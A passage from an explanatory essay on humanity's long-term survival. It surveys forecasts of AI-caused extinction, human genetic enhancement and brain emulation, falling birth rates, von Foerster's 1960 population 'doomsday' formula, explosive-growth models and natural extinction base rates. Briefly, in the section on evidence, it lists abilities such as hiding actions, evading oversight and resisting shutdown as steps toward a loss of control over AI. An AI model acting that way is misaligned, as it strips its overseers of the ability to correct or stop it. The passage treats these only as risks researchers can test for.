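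An industrial takeover would also take time. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who takes the danger seriously, estimates that if AI takes over, there is about a 25% chance that humans go extinct within the following 300 years. Three hundred years is about eleven generations, so even if AI does end the species, people alive today might not be among its last generations.

### The tournament and the surveys

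The most detailed forecasts of extinction come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022. Its participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other risks. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally saw another team's arguments. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be scored in time to pay the winners, the institute offered prizes for good written arguments and for predicting other participants' answers.

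Forecasters in the XPT answered separate questions about extinction (a population below 5,000) and global catastrophe (the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years). Some other surveys combined extinction with disempowerment, which people could survive.

| What the question covers | Who answered, and when | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 2100 | 0.38% |
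| Extinction caused by AI | XPT experts, 2022 | 2100 | 3% |
| Extinction from any cause | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 2100 | 1% |
| Extinction from any cause | XPT experts, 2022 | 2100 | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 2100 | 2.1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | XPT experts, 2022 | 2100 | 12% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI, if progress is slow | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | 2100 | 2% |
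| Catastrophe caused by AI, if progress is rapid | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | 2100 | 10% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | AI Impacts researchers, October 2023 | No date | 5% (mean 16%) |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | AI Impacts researchers, December 2024 | No date | 10% (mean 18%) |
| Extinction or disempowerment from any cause | 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk, February 2026 | 2100 | 25% (mean 34%) |

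Only the first two rows give estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone this century. The 25% in the last row, often quoted beside them, also covers futures in which everyone lives and risks other than AI. One attendee put the chance of extinction itself below 10%, and another thought full extinction would be fairly hard to bring about.

The LEAP figures come from the panel's ninth wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Each figure assumes one of these scenarios, so the experts' overall estimate presumably lies between 2% and 10%. They put the risk by 2050 at 1% in the slow scenario and 5% in the rapid one, half their estimates for 2100.

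The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. If progress is rapid, the experts gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100.

### From catastrophe to extinction

LEAP did not report a figure for extinction, but the XPT gives a rough way to estimate one. As an illustration, divide the XPT's median for AI extinction by its median for AI catastrophe:

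- Superforecasters: 0.38% / 2.1% = about 18%
- Experts: 3% / 12% = 25%

XPT participants thought that between a fifth and a quarter of the catastrophes AI might cause would lead to human extinction. If the same share holds for LEAP, its 10% catastrophe risk in the rapid scenario implies an extinction risk of roughly 2%, and its 2% catastrophe risk in the slow scenario implies about 0.4%.

This is not a LEAP forecast, and the conversion could mislead. The two groups were made up of different people and answered almost four years apart, and a ratio of medians may not match any individual's opinion. The share may also depend on how capable AI becomes. A weak system misused by people might kill a tenth of humanity and no more, while a superintelligence that had killed that many might well be able to kill the rest. If so, 2% would be too low for the rapid world.

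The corresponding share for nuclear war in the XPT was only about 2% among superforecasters and 7% among experts. So the participants thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction, presumably because an AI could keep pursuing the survivors. RAND's analysis of nuclear weapons fits well with their low estimates for nuclear war.

### Why the groups disagree

The XPT experts gave AI extinction about eight times the probability that the superforecasters did. Both groups answered the same question, so wording can't explain the gap. They discussed it for months and had incentives to argue well, but neither group moved the other very much. The gap was evidently not mainly due to arguments that either side hadn't heard before.

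Some of the disagreement probably comes from how people form their initial estimates. Many forecasters start with how rarely similar events have happened and adjust from there, while many AI experts start with how the technology works and ask what would stop it from causing extinction. Because Homo sapiens has never gone extinct and no superintelligence has ever existed, these approaches produce unusually different initial estimates.

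Who chooses to take part also matters, most obviously at a summit on existential risk, which mainly attracts people who already take the danger seriously. AI Impacts avoids part of this problem by keeping its invitations vague. Superforecasters earned their title on questions that resolved within months or a few years, which tests judgement well but doesn't test skill at forecasting 2100.

Their record on AI is not especially good either. In the XPT, superforecasters gave about a 2% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave about 9%. Two companies announced in July 2025 that their AI systems had reached it. However, the institute later checked the tournament's short-range forecasts and found that people who feared extinction had not been noticeably more accurate overall than those who didn't, so the XPT gives little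 reason to trust one side over the other because of its record.

People can have incentives to play the risk up or down. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told the Los Angeles Times that doomsday arguments are tempting for AI companies because they help recruit certain kinds of people. But forecasters also have a reason to give low probabilities of extinction, since a forecast of 0.1% will look right as long as anyone survives to check it.

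The AI Impacts figures also show how much the wording of a question can matter. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,321 researchers for the chance that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and their median answer was 5%. It asked another group for the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The second question covers only some of the ways AI could cause that outcome, so its answer should not be higher. Mentioning a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

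People who seem to disagree about AI may really disagree about what counts as a disaster. At an earlier RAND panel reported by The Debrief, Nidhi Kalra and Jonathan Welburn thought AI was not currently an irreversible threat, and Kalra stressed how resilient the species is. Benjamin Boudreaux and Jeff Alstott thought AI did threaten humanity's future, but they had more than extinction in mind, so all four could have given the same probability that AI would kill everyone.

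People also struggle to estimate very small probabilities. Few have a feel for the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million, and many choose a round number such as 1% or 5% when they mean "unlikely but possible". In an earlier experiment with members of the public, the Forecasting Research Institute asked some people for odds in the form "1 in X" and showed them examples of rare events. Their estimates of extinction risk were several orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in percentages. Any single median below about 5% is therefore hard to interpret, including the superforecasters' 0.38%.

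Neither the mean nor the median estimate represents a view that most researchers share, because their answers vary widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of answers to the 2023 AI Impacts question ran from 0% to 70%. A minority with very high estimates pulls the mean to 16%, more than three times the median.

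Kauk also put the question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among the researchers. More expensive models tended to give higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Surveys or experts came up in 18% of the models' explanations, and Kauk concludes that the answers probably repeat what people have already published. A chatbot's estimate of extinction risk is therefore likely to reflect existing human estimates without showing how widely they differ.

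### What evidence would narrow the gap

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI spend eight weeks debating 11 who were not. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still about 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. The best they found was whether independent testers would discover that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

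The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at roughly 30%, and the worried group put it at roughly 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about timing, which matters a great deal for whether people alive today are among the last generations.

LEAP's experts think the risk by 2100 is five times higher if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow, so forecasters would learn more from four years of slow or rapid progress than from another debate. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what AI would have to get much better at before people could lose control of it: planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Researchers can test all of these abilities under controlled conditions. If otherwise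 very capable systems failed at several of them, that would be good evidence for the sceptics.

Smaller disasters would be informative too, mainly because of how governments responded to them. The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Both groups think that if such an event happens, it is as likely as not to come by 2035. They most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. The event by itself would be little evidence about extinction, since industrial accidents have killed far more than 50 people without threatening the species. But some of the panel's optimists expect early disasters to lead to protective rules before anything kills a tenth of humanity, and a weak response to a serious accident would be a reason to doubt that.

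The most useful evidence on the physical question would be how long machines can keep running without people. Engineers could measure how much of the maintenance robots do at a data centre or power station, and how long the site would run if the staff stopped coming. They could then measure the same things at the mines and factories that supply its spare parts. As long as these sites would run for only days or weeks without staff, an AI that killed its maintainers would soon stop working too. If that rose to years, the strongest obstacle RAND identified would be gone, and forecasters who rely on it would have to raise their estimates.

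## How fast human beings themselves could be changed

Homo sapiens could also end without anyone dying early, if people altered themselves or their children enough. In 2017, Harari expected something like this to happen within a century or two. One reason it would take so long is that changing an embryo affects only the person who grows from it, so people already alive would stay as they are until they die, unless somebody finds a way to transform adults.

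### The people born before the change

About 132 million babies were born in 2024, according to Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024). Even if every baby born worldwide from 2045 onwards had altered genes, unaltered people born in 2044 would turn 56 in 2100, and many older people would still be alive.

The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024*, still the current edition, projects a world population of 10.2 billion in 2100. According to the Pew Research Center, about 2.4 billion people will then be 65 or older, and the median age will be 42. That puts 5.1 billion people over 42, about 2.7 billion of them under 65. If those 2.7 billion are spread fairly evenly by age, roughly 1 billion will be between 56 and 64. Together with the people 65 or older, they would bring the unaltered to about 3.4 billion, a third of humanity and about as many people as were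 alive in the mid-1960s. The youngest of them could live into the 2160s.

A real change would start more slowly. If the share of babies born altered rose steadily from zero in 2045 to 100% in 2100, only about a third of the people alive in 2100 would be altered.

Even this slow replacement would end the species only if some technology could change human babies or adults so much that biologists would classify them as another species.

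### Choosing among embryos

The mildest of these technologies, embryo selection, does not alter genes. In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory, usually producing several embryos. A clinic can read the DNA of a few cells from each embryo and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on a trait. The parents then choose which embryo to implant.

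Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, estimated how much embryo selection could raise intelligence. They assumed that the genetic potential of one couple's embryos varies with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of ten embryos would gain 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. Each additional embryo adds less. The best of a hundred is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 19 points.

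But a clinic has to know which embryo is best. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani and colleagues (2019) found that choosing embryos by the genetic scores available at the time would give an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points, or 2.5 centimetres of height. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work*, they simulated the embryos of real and invented couples, and the best of ten was about three IQ points above the average. They also checked large families, and in most of them the child with the highest score for height was not the tallest.

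Better polygenic scores will raise these figures, but slowly. The gain grows with the square root of the share of variation a score captures, so a score must capture four times as much to double the gain. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the upper limit on the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos at 9 IQ points, and *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts it at 6. For comparison, siblings differ by about 12 points on average.

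IVF clinics in some countries already offer to screen embryos for their risk of diseases that involve many genes, according to the review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*. In 2025 the American companies Nucleus Genomics and Herasight also began to offer predictions of intelligence. *Foretelling the Future*, another review, still calls such screening experimental because most of the evidence comes from models rather than from children.

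Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over 50 years. They saw more potential in combining it with eggs and sperm grown from stem cells. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* describes this idea, which Shulman first set out in 2009. Scientists would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and repeat the process. Only an embryo from the last round would become a child. Five rounds of selection might take a few years instead of about 125, and could shift a trait by several standard deviations. Scientists have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but nobody has done this with people.

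A person produced by many rounds of selection might be cleverer than anyone who has ever lived, but would still be Homo sapiens by the interbreeding test. Selection only collects variants that people already carry, so this person's chromosomes would pair normally with anyone else's.

### Editing embryos

Gene editing can introduce changes that neither parent carries. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos that became twin girls, and a third edited child was born later. He wanted to make the children resistant to HIV by disabling the gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. His data suggested that the edits did not match the natural protective variant and that some of the twins' cells lacked them, a condition called mosaicism. He spent three years in prison for the experiment.

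Several American start-ups have taken up the idea since 2025:

- *Preventive*, in San Francisco, has raised $30 million. Its backers include Sam Altman and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to press reports relayed by the Slovenian parenting site Bibaleze.si's *Otroci po naročilu*. Its founder says that it is doing preclinical research and has no current plans to implant embryos.
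- *Manhattan Genomics* shut down in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders, as Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports.
- *Origin Genomics*, in New York, is the next company of Cathy Tie, who co-founded Manhattan Genomics. Origin Genomics said at its launch that it would only do research, on severe inherited diseases.
- *Bootstrap Bio* has also considered using edited embryos in pregnancies, according to Undark.

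NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes a visit to Origin's laboratory in September. Origin's scientists take stem cells from embryos donated by families with genetic disorders and test which editing molecules can correct the mutation. Tie showed the reporters cells glowing green where the editor had entered, and called this "the very first step". Using an edited embryo to make a baby is illegal in the United States, Britain and many other countries. Preventive has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates, so a ban in one country may only move the work to another.

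Some supporters want to do much more than prevent disease. About 100 people met in Berkeley in June 2025 to discuss the future of reproduction, including how to engineer smarter and stronger children. The physicist Stephen Hsu told them that historians would highlight the meeting when they studied how "humans seized control of their own evolution".

Genetic engineers are very far from splitting the human species. Correcting one mutation changes a few letters in a genome of about three billion, while any two unrelated people already differ at several million places. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects, and every extra edit adds a risk of cutting the DNA in the wrong place. Engineers would also have to add a barrier to reproduction. Rearranged chromosomes might provide one, but about one person in a thousand has two chromosomes fused together, and most of these people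 can have children with partners who don't, though with more miscarriages. No company has announced plans for such a barrier, and parents would have little reason to buy one, since it would shrink their child's choice of partners.

Safety testing would also take decades. The first edited children are only about eight years old. A cautious regulator would want to see edited children reach adulthood in good health, and perhaps have healthy children of their own, before letting millions of parents use gene editing. If a legal trial began in 2035, its first subjects would turn 25 around 2060.

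### Implants in the brain

Adults can already get brain implants, but very few have the kind that might lead to a merger. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, counted three people with paralysis who had received Neuralink's device in one of its trials, and the company has added more since. The implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a robot inserts into the brain. It lets people move a computer cursor by thinking, and the three were using it for about six and a half hours a day. In one person, some of the threads slipped out of place after surgery, and engineers adjusted the software to make up for the lost signals.

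The device transmits up to 8 bits per second, against roughly 40 for ordinary speech. That is a huge gain for someone who can't move, but it offers little to someone who can talk and type. The device has about one electrode for every 84 million neurons in the brain. The amount that scientists can record from animal brains at one time has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling about every two and a half years. If the number of electrodes in human implants doubled at that pace, it would take about 50 years to reach 1% of the number of neurons in the brain. Kurzweil's timetable requires a far denser link in the 2030s.

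Implants can't make a new species at any density, because children don't inherit them.

### Copying a whole brain

Researchers call uploading whole-brain emulation if the copy works the same way internally as the original brain. Zanichelli and colleagues contrast this with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer, whereas a true emulation would contain the memory.

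The fruit fly's brain is the one scientists have come furthest in mapping and modelling. They have mapped its roughly 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections between them, and checking the map by hand took 33 person-years. One team used the map to build a simple computer model, which got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming. But the model's neurons stay inactive until stimulated, and it leaves out most of the chemical signals that change how a real brain behaves from one hour to the next.

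A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 600,000 times as many as a fly's. The largest piece anyone has mapped in enough detail is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Experts had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells when the map was first released. At current speeds, scanning one human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes.

News reports sometimes describe simulations "at the scale of the human brain". One such simulation runs 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, at least 65 times more slowly than a real brain. Its builders set the connections from coarse brain scans and statistics, so it doesn't copy any particular person's brain. A real copy would also need to reproduce how each neuron behaves, and Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to record all of a living human's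 neurons individually. Researchers would have to infer the behaviour from the structure, which they can't yet do reliably even in small animals. Fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

If brain emulation worked, the people emulated would immediately cease to be Homo sapiens, because the mapping methods require a dead brain cut into very thin slices.

### What a superintelligence could speed up

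The research described so far moves at the pace of human scientists. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. If AI began rapidly improving itself, the pace might be faster still, and how far away a goal is today would be a poor guide to when people will reach it.

AI could transform brain mapping, for example. Experts spent more than three and a half hours correcting each neuron in the human sample. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. That is too much to do by hand, but newer AI methods have already cut some of the main errors at least tenfold. A superintelligence might also work out how brain structure determines behaviour, or find a way to scan a brain without slicing it.

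It could do much less to shorten the time children take to grow up. If Amodei's five to ten years began in 2035 and produced a safe method for rewriting embryos by 2045, the date used in the calculation above, a third of humanity would still be unaltered in 2100, even with every parent on earth taking part.

Changing adults would avoid this delay. Doctors already edit the blood-forming cells of adults with sickle-cell disease, and much more advanced medicine might rebuild other tissues in the same way. The changes would not pass to a patient's children unless doctors also altered the patient's eggs or sperm. Of the ways to change adults, uploading would most clearly take people out of the species.

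Uploading everyone would still need an enormous industry. To upload 10.2 billion people over 50 years would mean processing about 560,000 a day, more than one and a half times the number of babies born each day. The 30,000 microscopes would take ten years to scan one person, so the work would have to go about two billion times faster. A superintelligence with its own factories might achieve that, but without one there is no realistic prospect of it this century.

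### What billions of people would accept

A technology that works may still reach only a minority. The first IVF baby was born in 1978, and nearly half a century later IVF accounts for fewer than one birth in a hundred. Most couples can conceive without it, at no cost and with much less trouble. Selecting or editing embryos on a large scale would require couples with no fertility problem to go through IVF. Nearly half of all pregnancies are unplanned, so those parents have no opportunity to select or edit an embryo.

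Many births also happen in places where such services will probably arrive last. The UN Population Division expects the populations of nine countries and areas, including Niger, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, to double between 2024 and 2054. Even if a method spread through every rich country, most of the world's babies could still be born without it.

Attitudes can change. In older surveys, between 13% and 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Approval of IVF was similarly low before 1978 and rose sharply after the first birth, according to the EA Forum article. Parents might also feel forced to test their embryos if other people's children were pulling ahead at school. But people can approve of a technology for others without using it themselves, as the small share of IVF births shows.

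Anders Sandberg, who wrote an early plan for brain emulation with Bostrom, expects humanity to divide. In an article for The Conversation, he predicts that some people will refuse enhancement on principle, even if it becomes as cheap and common as mobile phones. The most enhanced people would eventually form one or more posthuman species, while those who refused would declare themselves the "real humans". He thinks most minds may end up as software, but he still pictures some people in the year one million who look more or less like us, though fewer than today.

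Population projections support his view that some Homo sapiens would survive. If 99% of the people projected for 2100 became something else, more than 100 million would still be Homo sapiens, about as many people as live in Vietnam today. Some of their children would leave, but a group that loses a tenth of its children this way keeps its size if women have about 2.3 children each. The Amish, Sandberg's model, have far more.

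Sandberg thinks that if biological humans die out, the most likely cause, apart from today's more immediate threats, is a lack of respect, tolerance and binding contracts between them and the posthumans. He hopes something like human rights law would protect them, but he gives no reason to think it would hold for a million years.

### Falling birth rates

The human population could also shrink because people have fewer children. Women now have 2.25 children on average, down from 3.31 in 1990, and a population needs about 2.1 to stay the same size in the long run. More than half of countries are already below that level. The UN Population Division projects that world population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall slightly by 2100.

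Such a decline would take a very long time to threaten the species. If women everywhere had 1.5 children, each generation would be 1.5/2.1, or about 71%, as large as the one before. Starting from 10.2 billion, the population would fall below 10,000 after about 41 generations, or about 1,200 years if a generation lasts 30 years. Even at 0.75 children per woman, South Korea's rate in 2024, it would take about 400 years. Both calculations assume that every group keeps having few children throughout. But communities with large families would make up a growing share of the population, and the average would probably rise again.

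Low birth rates would slow a transformation of humanity by genetic engineering. With fewer babies, people born before the change would remain a larger share of the population for longer.

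## What long-run trends and base rates suggest

Some people try to estimate how long Homo sapiens has left without judging what future AI will be able to do. They extend the curves of population and economic growth, look up how long other species have lasted, or treat people alive today as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. Their answers depend heavily on which record they choose, and range from infinite growth within decades to hundreds of thousands more years of human life.

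### The formula that reached infinity in 2026

In November 1960 the journal Science published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his University of Illinois colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They calculated that the human population would become infinite on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. They expected our great-great-grandchildren to be "squeezed to death" rather than to starve, because technology had always kept up with the number of people to feed.

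Their argument began with a difference between people and fruit flies in a bottle. Crowded flies compete for food, so their numbers level off. People can communicate and cooperate against nature, so a larger population might deal with dangers better and grow faster. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the population *N*, which means that *N* grows by *N*²/*K* a year, where *K* is a constant. 1/*N* then falls by 1/*K* every year. At that steady rate, it reaches zero on a definite date, when *N* becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays the same, never reaches infinity.

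Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted the idea to 24 published estimates of world population and got

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *t* is the year, and 0.87 of a year falls in mid-November. The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7%. Under it, each doubling takes about half of the time left before the final date.

Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) gives the years in which the population passed several milestones. The formula's values for the middle of the same years are easy to work out:

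| Year | Formula, in billions | Actual, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.8 | About 1 |
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 2022 | 42 | 8 |
| 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

The formula gives a population of about 62 trillion on 12 November 2026, one day before its end date, with a little over two square metres of land per person.

According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), demographers wrote to Science calling the paper "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". For a long time, the formula predicted population growth better than they did. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes the economist Javier Birchenall, who reviewed the paper for Science that October, as saying that conventional projections repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s. As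 late as 1987, Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". SciTechDaily says the population fell behind the formula around 1993, while the mathematician Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has it still ahead in 1994. The actual and predicted population curves crossed at about that time, so a small difference in the population figures would explain the disagreement.

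### Why the fit failed

In the formula, the yearly growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which gives 1.5% in 1960, 5% in 2007 and 99% a year before the end. Even populations with very high birth rates have only about 50 births a year per 1,000 people, so 5% growth would have required such birth rates everywhere and no deaths. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev makes this point about the limits of fertility in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*.

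Ediev attributes the past acceleration mostly to falling death rates, above all among children. Sanitation and better food kept more children alive, but this effect could not last, because once nearly all children survive, few deaths are left to prevent. Parents then chose to have fewer children. According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, world population growth peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, three years after the paper appeared. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that the paper described population growth correctly just as the pattern was ending.

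This change did not show in the population total for thirty years. Real growth in the early 1960s was well above the formula's 1.5%, so the population stayed above the formula's curve even while growth slowed. The real growth rate fell below the formula's in the mid-1970s, almost twenty years before the population itself did. Watching the growth rate is also a better way to tell whether a trend in AI is breaking than watching the level.

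Von Foerster and his colleagues gave their date a margin of error of five and a half years, which covered only the uncertainty in fitting the curve to past data. It left out the much larger uncertainty about whether growth would keep following the curve.

To avoid the crush, they also proposed a "peoplo-stat", named after the thermostat. It would hold the population steady by roughly halving the birth rate, for example by taxing families with more than two children. The world's birth rate has since fallen by slightly more than half. China and India used coercion, but the economic demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that their birth rates would probably have fallen anyway.

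Von Foerster may never have expected his forecast to come true. The date was his 115th birthday, and Time reported in 1960 that he did not really believe in an infinite population. The historian MacEachern notes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster had trained as a magician and defended the paper with a straight face. He once sent Science a withering rebuttal of a critical letter, then had to rewrite it hurriedly when he learned the letter was a joke.

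Birchenall thinks the mathematics was sound and the mistake was to treat a passing phase as a universal law. He points out that someone in 200 BCE who extended the trend since the beginning of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000. He is similarly cautious about AI, and thinks present rates of progress may be real and important without leading to endless acceleration. He also jokingly extends Japan's population decline of 0.77% a year to the whole planet and finds it empty on 5 May 3108, though by simple compounding about two million people would still be left. Careful projections change too. The UN Population Division now gives an 80% chance that world population will peak this century, up from about 30% ten years earlier.

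### Growth in the world economy

Unlike an infinite population, another great acceleration in the economy would not be absurd, because there have been at least two. In a 2000 paper, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, divided two million years of world output into growth modes, each with a steady doubling time. Output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode. Each new mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the last. If a fourth arrived and the pattern held, the economy would double about every two weeks.

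Hanson was right to say that his data suggested this only weakly, because two transitions are very few to generalise from. The 6.3-year doubling time also comes from his fitted model. At the roughly 3% growth of recent decades, output doubles in about 23 years, and the same speed-up would shorten that to one to two months.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy fitted a hyperbolic model to world output since 10,000 BCE. He included random shocks so that the model would produce a range of possible histories and he could check how surprising each real period was. The model's median date for output becoming infinite is 2047. But growth since about 1970 has been slower than the model predicted, much as population growth fell below von Foerster's curve. Roodman does not believe that output can be infinite. He takes the result as a sign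 that the world economy is unstable, and that the same feedback could end in collapse if growth destroyed the resources it depends on.

Both models rely on figures for the distant past that are mostly guesses. Nobody measured the output of the ancient world, so economists multiply an estimated population by an assumed income not far above subsistence. Estimates of the population in 10,000 BCE range from about one million to ten million. Many of the later figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and the economic historian Timothy Guinnane argued in 2023 that scholars should not treat such numbers as data. The researcher Ben Garfinkel concluded in 2020 that the record is too poor to distinguish a smooth hyperbola from a few separate jumps, such as farming and industry. If growth followed a smooth curve, past growth would lead to the next acceleration, but if it came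 in jumps, another jump would need a new cause, and nobody could use the old figures to predict when it would come.

There is better evidence that more people produce more discoveries. The economist Michael Kremer pointed out in 1993 that rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off several populations from one another. If larger populations have more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time European ships reconnected them. Eurasia and Africa together had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. On tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, people had died out. Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in their crops and animals, but the comparison does not depend on accurate population totals.

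### Could AI restart the acceleration?

For most of history, better technology fed more people, who then improved technology further. This feedback loop weakened when richer families stopped having more children. AI could restore it, because a company can spend its earnings on computers that run more AI workers, without waiting the twenty years it takes to raise a human worker.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then both at the research group Epoch, asked in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) whether AI could raise world growth about tenfold, to roughly 30% a year, at which output doubles every 2.6 years. Twice as many workers with twice as much equipment can produce about twice as much. If some of the new workers do research, their discoveries make output more than double. The extra income then pays for still more AI workers. This feedback runs through the whole economy, so it is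 broader than AI research speeding itself up.

The number of AI workers could grow quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (hardware and software efficiency combined) grows at least tenfold a year. If that continued for ten years, each copy of an AI that can run today could become ten billion copies, more than the number of people on Earth. They do not consider this certain, since investment would have to keep growing and chips and algorithms would have to keep improving.

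Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks, the difficulty of aligning AI, and the possibility that automation will be slow. They thought most of these were unlikely to be decisive. A factory needs land, metal and permits no matter how many digital workers its owner can hire. They left open how much such limits would matter. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be very confident of it.

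That is a reasonable conclusion. Growth has become a hundred times faster more than once, so it is hard to insist that it could never do so again. But von Foerster's formula fitted two thousand years of data and still failed when one link in the feedback broke. Even if output did grow explosively, we couldn't infer from this whether people were still having children, because output could grow that fast with eight billion very rich humans or with no humans at all.

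### How long species last

The fossil record suggests a much lower risk. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which corresponds to an extinction risk of about 0.01% a century. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species, lasted well over a million years. These lifetimes also include pseudo-extinctions, in which a species evolves into a new one instead of dying out.

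In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated an upper limit on the risk of human extinction from natural causes. If the chance of extinction in any one year is *μ*, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is (1 − *μ*)^200,000. That is less than one in a million if *μ* is 1 in 14,000, and about 10% if *μ* is 1 in 87,000. They concluded that the annual risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000, or roughly 0.1% a century. The record of the whole genus *Homo*, which goes back about two million years, suggests a risk about ten times lower still.

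The three researchers tested for survivorship bias and found that it was unlikely to affect their limits. The concern is that nobody could have done this calculation if humans had died out, so our survival might prove little. But if natural risk were high, most people able to ask about it would live early in their species' history, not after 200,000 years of it. The researchers' figures also agree with the record of other mammals.

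The calculation covers asteroids, volcanoes and natural diseases, including unknown ones, because people faced all of these for the whole period. It does not cover hazards that people have created. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and the same method at the same 10% level allows an annual risk of up to 2.8% from them, or 94% over a century. Surviving for 81 years is not enough to rule out a risk that high, but the actual risk may be far lower. Nobody has yet lived alongside a superintelligence, so the method gives no limit for that danger.

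Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from any cause at 1%, and experts put it at 6%. The natural extinction rate is too low to account for more than a small part of either figure, so both groups must have been thinking almost entirely of dangers that people create.

People who fear AI might prefer to compare its arrival with that of a more capable species. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within a few thousand years of Homo sapiens spreading across Europe, and many large animals died out soon after people reached the Americas and Australia. These cases suggest a far higher risk than the typical lifespan of a mammal species does. But applying them to AI means assuming that it would compete with people as another animal would, and most of the disagreement is about that assumption.

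### The doomsday argument

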